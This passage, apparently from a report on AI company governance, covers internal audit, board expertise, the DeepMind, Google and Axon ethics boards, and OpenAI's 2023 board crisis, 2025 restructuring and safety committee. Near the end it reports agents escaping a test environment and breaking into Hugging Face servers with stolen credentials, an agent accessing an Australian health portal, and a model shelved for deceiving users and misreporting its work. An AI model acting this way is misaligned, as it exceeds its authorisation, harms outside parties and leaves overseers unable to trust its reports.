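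In a company without reporting thresholds, the directors probably see only "passed after mitigation" in their quarterly papers, some weeks after the launch. The engineer could file a report through the anonymous channel that California's law requires, but the directors may not see that report until the end of the quarter either.

Now suppose the rule is that any first result over the limit goes to the risk team, regardless of later results. The risk team logs the nine failures on Tuesday evening and alerts the chair of the audit committee on Wednesday. The chair asks internal audit to look at the second test. An auditor learns that the engineers had tuned the filter on the original 200 prompts, so the second test, which reused them, couldn't show whether the filter worked on others. The auditor has someone outside the project write 200 new prompts, and the model helps with eight of them.

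The committee meets on Friday and hears from the research lead, then from the engineer and the auditor with no senior managers in the room. If its charter lets it hold back a release, it can do so that afternoon and hire an outside tester to check the next version of the filter. Otherwise it can only recommend a delay to the full board, where the chief executive can argue for launching on time and a majority may agree.

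### The three lines of defence

The company in this example divides its staff into three lines, as banks have done for years. The research lead belongs to the first line, the people who build the product and manage its risks day to day. The risk team is the second line, which advises and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line, which checks the work of the other two.

Schuett (2022) explained how AI companies could adopt this model in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. Big technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors already, but Schuett thought those auditors often neglected the harm AI could do to society and should "bring AI to internal audit". The smaller research labs of the time, such as OpenAI and DeepMind, usually had no internal auditors and needed to start an internal audit team or at least give one person the job.

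Five months later, Schuett (2023) argued for the third line in more detail in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is. Internal auditors could also attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether a company was following its published safety framework. They could be a trusted contact for an engineer whose manager had threatened to fire them. Judging by public information, Schuett concluded that none of the leading developers had an internal audit team.

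There is little evidence that all this works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% reported that their organisation used the three lines model, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. Many banks used some version of it before or after the 2008 financial crisis and still had scandals later, though they may have applied it badly. The evidence for internal audit on its own is better. In a study of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But the study was small, measured only perceptions, and covered companies very unlike an AI lab.

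Schuett also concedes that senior managers can capture internal auditors, including by informal means such as being friendly to those who raise few problems. Because the second line sees mostly what the first line shows it, all three lines can rely on the same incomplete test while each is reassured by the other two.

Developers had adopted only part of this by the end of 2025. Gomez and colleagues found that developers were commissioning outside tests of particular models and obtaining security certificates, but saw little evidence that anyone was checking the company as a whole, including whether it followed its own safety framework. The strongest new pressure comes from the European Union's code of practice, which requires the results of such checks to reach the board or an equivalent body. The code lets companies use internal auditors, outside firms or both. Gomez and colleagues favour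 using both under an internal head of audit, who can see the most sensitive material and bring in specialists for the rest.

### Too busy, and not expert enough

The audit committee already has a lot to oversee besides AI. At 78% of the Fortune 100 companies EY studied, up from 62% in 2019, it oversees cybersecurity as well as the accounts and the outside auditor. If a committee meets eight times a year for three hours and gives a tenth of its time to AI, it spends 2.4 hours a year on it. A separate AI committee would help less than it might seem to, because a board of ten or twelve people has to staff all its committees from the same directors. Moving cybersecurity or privacy to another committee could free as much of the audit committee's time.

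It is harder to tell how much directors know. Estimates of the share of S&P 500 directors with AI expertise differ enormously:

- 2.7% in 2025, in figures from the Conference Board, a business research group, that PR Newswire's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* (2026) carries;
- 5% in 2026, according to Henderson and Smith, who counted directors whose AI experience the company cited in its proxy statement;
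- about a fifth of non-executive directors in June 2026, in the ISS data that Morgan Stanley used.

These figures cannot all measure the same thing. EY found that the experience companies listed ranged from building AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Of the directors whom ISS credits with AI skills, 62% joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, which suggests that many companies probably added AI expertise by changing how they describe existing directors. *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) summarises a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, in which only 23% rated their board as highly literate in AI.

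Boards do not seem to prioritise recruiting specialists either. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* of about 600 directors, 81% said fit with the board's culture was very important in a new director, while 27% said the same of specialised expertise in areas such as AI or cybersecurity. One argument for this caution is that a lone specialist takes up a seat and the other directors may defer to that person. MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance* offers two alternatives: training the whole board or having an independent expert report to it regularly.

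None of these surveys compares how often AI goes wrong at companies with and without expert directors. The closest evidence comes from ISS, which found that in the five sectors with the most AI-skilled boards, companies with expert directors were more likely to have a formal AI policy. The directors may have asked for the policy, or companies that take AI seriously may be more likely to have both. The finding also doesn't show whether anyone follows the policy.

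AI developers still have good reason to appoint expert directors, because someone has to understand what the auditor tells them. In the hypothetical launch, a director with no technical background could easily have accepted the second test, in which the model failed only once. A director who knew how engineers tune filters would have asked which prompts the engineers had used. But that director would also have needed to know about the first test, and only the reporting rule guaranteed that they would be told about it.

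## Google and DeepMind: ethics boards the owner could close

A company can ask outsiders to judge its AI without giving them any say in choosing its directors. These outsiders usually sit on an ethics board or advisory council, which reviews plans and products and advises managers. Google has tried this several times, starting when it bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014.

### The board nobody would name

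Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can match or beat people at any intellectual task. Google bought the company for $600 million, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* in The Economist's magazine 1843. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* put the price closer to $500 million. It also reported that Google had to create an "ethics board" as a condition of the sale, though it was unclear what that meant in practice.

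Outsiders learned little more over the next three years. The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies about the board. Senior people at DeepMind had confirmed that it existed, but the company would not say who its members were, what they discussed or whether they had ever met.

Hodson reported five years after the sale that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the deal. The contract put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it came to exist, under the ethics board's control. One anonymous source said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

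Even if the sources were right, the contract had two weaknesses. It covered AGI, so someone would have to decide that a system counted as AGI, and anything DeepMind built before then might not be covered. DeepMind could also sue if Google broke the contract, but Google was its only shareholder, and a sole shareholder can normally replace the directors who would have to bring the case.

DeepMind's health work was outside the AGI agreement. In 2016 the company set up a division to build Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Streams needed hospital records, so Suleyman created an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. One of them, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. According to Hodson's sources, Bracken thought the panel was mostly for show, and Suleyman had scoffed at a request to give its members the powers of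 non-executive directors. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, defended it as "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Google would absorb the division, and gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised two years earlier that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind answered that its contracts would move to Google only if the hospitals consented. The hospitals could therefore refuse the transfer, which the panel could not do.

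### Three years of talks

Hassabis and Suleyman also tried to separate DeepMind from Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), citing a book by Sebastian Mallaby, reports that they persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-off. Lawyers and bankers then spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind leave.

Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the terms. Among other options, DeepMind's leaders had suggested a partial spin-off or a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. In a partial spin-off, Google would have kept some shares, and its control would have depended on how many votes they carried. A non-profit usually has no shareholders, so Google would have lost the ordinary means of choosing directors. Either structure could have made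 room for independent directors whom Google had not picked.

DeepMind had little bargaining power in these talks. It lost £282 million in 2017, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million. Hoffman's $1 billion, roughly £775 million at that year's exchange rate, would have covered less than three years of such losses. The founders' best leverage was the loyalty of their researchers, who might have followed them to a rival. But one of Hodson's sources suggested that Alphabet had added two years to the time the founders had to stay to receive their full payment from the sale.

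Google called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. This is hard to reconcile with Hodson's account, in which the founders sat on a board with legal control of the most important technology. The two accounts may describe different bodies, or the board's membership may have changed. The founders probably did not think the 2014 contract was enough, since they spent years seeking independence.

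### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its next ethics body much more openly. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs and chief legal officer, presented the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council at a conference on 26 March 2019, as MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) reported. The council was to consider hard cases, such as facial recognition, under the AI principles Google had published the year before. Google named eight members in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) and planned four meetings that year, starting in April, followed by a published report.

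The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. Google also chose Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees signed an open letter asking for James's removal over views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) noted that the choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, revived worries about military uses of AI.

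Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, left within a week and said the council was not the "right forum" for these questions, Mobile World Live reported. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that he declined the invitation, while other accounts say he resigned.

Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and wrote that the council "can't function as we wanted". The employees had no formal power over the council either, but Google depended on their work, so they had more influence than the council probably would have had.

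Google had a reasonable case for a politically diverse council, since its products affect people of all political views. But Google had picked every member itself, so it could not point to an independent selection process when its staff objected.

### Axon and the drones

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted three years. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes how it worked. The company's directors appointed the first members. The board held two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between, and published two annual reports. Members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 if they attended both. An outside organisation, the Policing Project, did research for the board and drafted its reports.

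In 2022 Axon announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools. It had not consulted its ethics board first, and nine of the eleven members resigned publicly in June. Axon paused the project as they left. Later that year it set up a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens".

The resignations were effective, but the members could resign only once. The board lost nine people who knew the company well, and Axon could decide what their successors would review.

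### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. The three boards differed on most of them.

| Design choice | DeepMind's board, from 2014 | Google's council, 2019 | Axon's board, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Control of AGI technology, according to Hodson | Advice on hard cases under Google's AI principles | Advice on AI and policing products |
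| Legal structure | Contract between DeepMind and Google | Panel set up by Google | Panel set up by Axon |
| Members | Names kept secret | Eight people chosen by Google | Eleven people, the first chosen by Axon's directors |
| Decisions | Binding on AGI, according to Hodson | Advice only | Advice only |
| Resources | Not disclosed | Four meetings planned | Two meetings a year, fees and research help |

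DeepMind's board had the strongest formal powers, but its secrecy limited public pressure on the company. A member's resignation could not embarrass the company much when the public did not know who the members were. Schuett and colleagues also point out that a contract cannot force a company to follow an ethics board's decision. At worst, a company that ignored the decision would be legally liable for breach of contract, and one as rich as Google could probably afford the damages.

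Google went wrong in choosing the board's members. The paper recommends that in many cases a special formation committee with enough time and expertise pick the first members, and says a board is more independent if it chooses their successors itself. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, and an unwelcome opinion should not count as one.

Axon's board had good people and some support, but it couldn't make the company consult it before announcing a product. If a rule had required that, the members would have seen the drone plan earlier. Axon could still have rejected their advice, but it would have had to do so knowingly.

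Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, shows that a company can give up some control to an ethics board. As of 2023 it was the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of that could make binding decisions. It had a budget of $20 million a year, and Meta paid several years' money in advance into a trust, which made it harder for the company to threaten the board's funding. Yet Meta appointed the trustees, and the binding power covered individual posts. Delaying a major AI model could cost Meta far more than restoring a deleted photograph.

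Like directors, members of all these bodies depended heavily on managers for information. Schuett and colleagues suggest that members get to know a few trusted employees and check what managers tell them against other sources, but people who meet twice a year have little chance to do this.

### What advice can do

Advisory bodies still have advantages. A company can create one without changing its charter or asking shareholders to vote. It can bring in a philosopher, a privacy researcher or a civil rights lawyer who would not want a director's legal duties. Members who have no duty of confidentiality, like those on DeepMind's health panel, can warn the public, which directors usually cannot do. Like internal auditors, advisers can also hear safety concerns that an engineer would not take to a manager.

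Internal groups can also be useful because they know the organisation and can get information more easily. Schuett and colleagues credit DeepMind's internal review committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes.

As with the three lines of defence, a safety team may test a model less thoroughly because it counts on the ethics board's review. Critics also speak of "ethics washing", in which a company uses such a board mainly for publicity. Schuett and colleagues conclude that an ethics board should be an extra layer of defence. They say a company could also let the board appoint one or more of its directors, in addition to giving advice.

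### Google DeepMind's councils today

DeepMind is now part of Google DeepMind, a larger unit that develops the Gemini models. The unit's safety councils are internal. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum that approves model releases and can therefore stop them. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, had access to Gemini 3 for testing, but Google decides whether to release a model.

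The same report describes an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors. The council makes recommendations to the board and to managers on the risks and opportunities of AGI. Because it includes directors, it has a direct route to people who can overrule the chief executive. However, it also advises on scientific projects and on spreading the benefits of AI, and some of its members come from the same senior management it might need to criticise.

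A third group, the AGI Safety Council, analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. Legg leads it, and it works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group (Google DeepMind, 2025). The latest version of the company's written safety rules, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds a section on governance and requires staff to assess some risks before a model reaches the most serious danger level.

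Managers can still rearrange the people who do this work. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, and answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The Launch Review forum is therefore part of a unit whose head is also responsible for developing Gemini.

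Later that month, news emerged that Google was moving a team of about 90 people who work on responsible AI out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some staff feared the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. The move separates the team from the managers who build Gemini, which could help it challenge them, but the lobbyists it joins also have an interest in how dangerous Google's models appear.

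Alphabet's directors could reverse any of these changes without a vote by any outside body. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to co-found a public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that a company that isn't publicly traded has room to make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for similar freedom. Alphabet is a founding investor in Dean's company and will supply its computing power, so the company will not be wholly independent of Google.

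## OpenAI: the board that fired its chief executive and the safety committee that followed

From 2019, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's directors had no duty to make money for investors. This was much of what DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for. In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the job within a week. OpenAI has since given a committee of directors the narrower power to hold back individual models. Two state attorneys general made that power a condition of accepting the company's new structure.

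### A nonprofit that controlled a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for those in the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

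Investors had no say over the directors. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary through a company it owned, and because the nonprofit had no shareholders, its directors chose their own successors. The subsidiary warned investors in its operating agreement that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

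OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a stake in the subsidiary, and barred those who did from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These limits were stricter than the stock exchanges' test of independence.

Hardly anyone outside the board could challenge it. The main exception was the state attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

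### The dismissal and the return

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements. Two of the six were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chair. The other four, who could outvote them, were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

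On Friday 17 November 2023 these four dismissed Altman. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Brockman lost the chair and resigned. Microsoft, which had learned of the decision only just before the public, offered both men jobs and said it would hire colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned.

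Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman accepted an outside review and did not get his board seat back until the following March.

### Two accounts of the reason

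WilmerHale, the law firm that conducted the review, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker notes. OpenAI published only a summary. According to it, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm also faulted the directors for moving quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. The Decoder's description of the review as clearing Altman is generous, because the firm could conclude that the board did not have to dismiss him without concluding that he had been candid with it.

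Toner gave the former directors' side in a podcast interview in May 2024, saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, had not known that Altman owned the company's start-up investment fund, and had on several occasions received inaccurate information from him about OpenAI's safety processes. Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that month that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had rejected the idea that safety concerns made the dismissal necessary, and said they had found Altman forthcoming.

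The review's finding doesn't refute Toner's complaint. A board can lose trust in a chief executive without thinking that any particular product is dangerous, but directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot rely on what they hear about safety testing. Without the review's full text, outsiders cannot tell how closely WilmerHale examined her complaint.

### Why the legal power was not enough

The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. If everyone who signed the letter had left, OpenAI would have lost about 90% of its staff. The nonprofit would still have controlled the company's name and models, but Microsoft, which already supplied the computers and had rights to use much of the technology, would have employed the people able to build the next model.

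That threat was effective even though the directors owed their duty to the mission and not to investors. If Altman did not return, the same people would probably do the same work at a company whose board answers to ordinary shareholders. A director who cared only about safety could therefore reasonably have voted to bring him back.

The staff also had money at stake, since many held equity and OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at around $86 billion. The rules on financial stakes covered the directors but not the 770 employees whose cooperation the directors needed. Money was probably not the only motive, because the directors had given the staff very little reason to support them. They had published no evidence and gone through two interim chief executives in three days.

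Better preparation might have changed the result. The directors could have lined up a successor, spoken to Microsoft first and explained at least one of their complaints. But Altman could have organised against them if word had leaked, and a detailed public accusation might have led to a lawsuit. It is also unclear whether any explanation would have won over employees who were about to sell shares.

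Employees had also prevailed at Google in 2019, when their protest ended the company's advisory council. The employees had no vote in either case. A board that plans to overrule managers has to consider whether the staff will go along with it. Staff are more likely to accept a month's delay to one product than the loss of a chief executive they like.

### A committee that could only advise

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, after another round of departures that included Sutskever and Jan Leike. The two had worked together on keeping future superintelligent systems under control, and Leike publicly criticised OpenAI for not taking that work seriously enough.

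The first version of the committee was weak. Its four members were Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Altman, and Nicole Seligman, the former Sony general counsel (OpenAI, 2024). They could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman ran the company whose decisions they were reviewing. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, treated the committee as a replacement for the safety team that Altman had just broken up. But that team had done research, which four directors could not take over.

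Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, followed in August. In September the board made Kolter chair, and Altman and Taylor left the committee, leaving Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman ten months earlier, so at least one member had already been willing to overrule him.

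The committee's powers grew at the same time. Fortune (2024) reported that it could now supervise safety evaluations of new models and delay a launch until its concerns were dealt with. OpenAI announced that the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board". That phrase left some doubt about whether the committee could hold back a model if the other directors disagreed.

### How a release decision reaches the committee

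Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written safety rules, a Safety Advisory Group of employees assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee has the right to intervene, but Stokel-Walker points out that having this right is different from using it.

If a release needs the committee's approval, it has to wait until managers persuade the members, whereas if the committee can only object, the release goes ahead unless members notice a problem in time. The 2025 agreement with California includes "an effective approval right" for the committee, but also describes this as consistent with existing practice, in which Altman made the decision. The committee may therefore have to approve each launch, or may only be able to stop one by objecting.

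Managers also supply most of the committee's information. OpenAI announced in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. If those leaders leave out a failed test, the members need another way to find out about it.

An episode from before the safety committee existed suggests that employees may hesitate to take concerns to directors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had written a memo on how poorly the company protected its models against theft. By his account, which thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8*, he shared the memo with the board after a serious security incident and received a formal warning from human resources for doing so. This is only one side's story, but an employee who heard it would still think twice before writing to a director.

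### The restructuring of 2025

The failed dismissal also led OpenAI to rethink its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company wanted to make it easier to raise capital. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the finances. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, worked alongside her. Former employees campaigned against the plan. Fortune reported that in 2025 twelve of them asked a federal judge to let them contribute to a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company and Altman. The former employees argued that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit roots.

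OpenAI changed course in May 2025 and agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The business became a public benefit corporation that October. Both attorneys general then agreed not to object, subject to conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) published California's conditions in a signed memorandum. The memorandum expressly leaves other litigation unaffected, so it did not settle Musk's claims.

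The memorandum gives the foundation a special class of shares, Class N. While the foundation holds them, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. In both states' terms, "sole" applies only to appointments, so the wording does not rule out other shareholders having some power to remove directors. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or, with an exception for some Class B shares, create new shares that carry a vote on directors.

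| Question | 2019–2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The nonprofit's directors choose their own successors and control the business | The foundation's directors still choose their own successors, and appoint the company's directors |
| What can they learn? | What managers report and what they ask for | The committee's chair also gets the safety information that goes to the company's board |
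| What can they stop? | Anything, including the chief executive's employment | The committee can halt a release, and the foundation can replace the company's directors |
| Who can remove them? | The nonprofit's other directors | The foundation's other directors, with two attorneys general watching |

The foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the $500 billion valuation of October 2025. A 10% rise in the company's value would add $13 billion to the money the foundation can spend on its charitable work. Its directors would not receive this money themselves, but they may find it hard to turn down $13 billion for medical research because of a risk that might never materialise. Anthropic's trust does not face this temptation because its special share has no claim on profits.

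### Two boards with mostly the same people

When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Altman sat on both boards, as did D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, so three of the safety committee's four members helped to run the business whose releases they could halt.

The foundation's board is supposed to correct the company's directors if they approve a risky launch, but nearly all its members would already have voted for the launch as company directors. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

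Directors who sit on both boards hear about the company's plans early and don't depend on a separate briefing written for the nonprofit. They could also act quickly, because both boards can meet on the same afternoon. A wholly separate board would be more detached, but, like DeepMind's health panel, it might learn of important decisions too late.

The attorneys general settled on a compromise under which the committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board and not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they are given. The quarterly reports of employees' concerns that directors must receive under California law should therefore also reach Kolter, the chair.

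Delaware also required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors, including the chair, who are not on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, became the second such director in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would also join the committee and observe the company's board without a vote. California's version of the condition refers to one "current" director besides the chair. Christiano was not a director when the memorandum was signed, so on a literal reading his appointment would not satisfy that condition.

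Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, which is odd because the training covers putting the mission ahead of the company's interests.

### A duty to consider only the mission

In most public benefit corporations, directors balance the public benefit against shareholders' returns. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission and ignore those returns. If holding back a model for a month over a safety concern would lose $1 billion in sales, an ordinary board could count the loss as a reason to release it, but OpenAI's board could not.

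Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original restructuring, welcomed the rule as "a critical foundational requirement". It also noted that the attorneys general's definition of a safety issue includes every action and decision the committee's members take in that role. The company's directors therefore cannot easily call a launch a commercial matter once the committee has taken it up. They can do so more easily if the committee stays silent, because nearly every release date involves both safety and money.

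The safety committee can demand safeguards or stop a release even when a model meets OpenAI's written safety thresholds. This is valuable because companies write their thresholds before they know what a new model can do. The committee also remains part of the foundation, so the company's directors cannot abolish it or rewrite its mandate. The foundation's board could, but it would have to tell California's attorney general before any material change.

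The memorandum also partly solves an enforcement problem in public benefit law, under which only shareholders can sue over how the board balances profit with other interests. California is a party to the agreement and can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Some of the foundation's directors must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors.

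But an attorney general who objects to such a change after receiving notice cannot veto it, and would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or a court to stop it. The office also has many other responsibilities and knows little about a model's risks beyond what OpenAI tells it, although for major transactions it can hire experts at the foundation's expense.

### If OpenAI lists its shares

Under the memorandum, public investors could buy most of OpenAI's shares after a stock market listing and still be unable to appoint its directors, as long as the foundation kept its Class N shares. OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, which stock exchanges exempt from several rules. But the memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, and its audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees to consist entirely of independent directors. OpenAI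 could not use the exchange's exemptions without breaching the memorandum.

The memorandum lets the foundation's directors give up the Class N shares. Investors might press them to do so before a listing, or offer a better price in return. California would get 21 days' notice if the foundation was about to lose its appointment right, and the public might have a chance to object.

A stock market listing could also make it harder to fire the chief executive again, as the board did in November 2023. Employees who own traded shares would see within minutes how much the firing had cost them. The foundation would have the same legal powers, but staff would have a stronger reason to resist their use.

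### Incidents before release

After the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's job covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only threats to humanity's survival (Fortune, 2025). He would not say whether the committee had ever stopped a release or insisted on changes, because its proceedings are confidential.

Two incidents in 2026 showed a limit to any power over releases. In June one of OpenAI's agents, a model that carries out tasks by itself, gained access to a portal of Australia's public health insurance system. In July a group of agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the group used stolen credentials and was looking for information it needed for a task. OpenAI was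 still testing the models involved in both incidents, so a committee that waited for a launch decision would have acted too late.

The committee's mandate covers how OpenAI develops models, so the committee could have asked beforehand how well the company isolated its tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats containment during research, monitoring of internal use and protections after release as separate stages. A board committee needs regular information on all three. The committee's most visible power is halting a release, but the earlier stages may now need more of its attention.

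OpenAI responded to the incidents by suspending the training in which its most capable models use tools. It also asked METR, the outside evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Both steps were serious, and the first was probably expensive. Public accounts attribute them to the company, and what part the committee played, if any, is unknown.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

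In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. With the right tools, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided that stronger safeguards made it acceptable to release the model, and GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September.

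In late September OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported back to users.

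This is the best public example of OpenAI putting a safety standard ahead of a launch date. But Jain is a manager, and Stanciuc describes the decision as the company's and does not mention the committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his delegate would normally have made the decision. The committee may have pressed for it in private. Or managers may have acted first because they expected the committee to object, in which case its power to veto influenced the decision without being used. They might also have cancelled the launch without a committee, since customers have little use for an agent that misreports what it has done.

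The committee would face a harder test if managers wanted to release a model and customers wanted to buy it, but the committee thought it too dangerous. No such case has become public. The shelved launch shows that OpenAI's internal testing can stop a model when the chief executive accepts the result, but the committee exists for cases in which he does not.

### Three researchers dismissed

A few days later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

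OpenAI accused the fired safety team members of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and it did not disclose what each person had allegedly done.

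The researchers replied in a letter addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking a story about Astra to the press. They also defended the conduct of each of the three, and Korbak gave further details in a post on X:

- In the post, which Forlini quotes, Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies while the investigation was under way, and Korbak had tried to follow them as they then stood.
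- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. He had done so in discussion with directors and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material.
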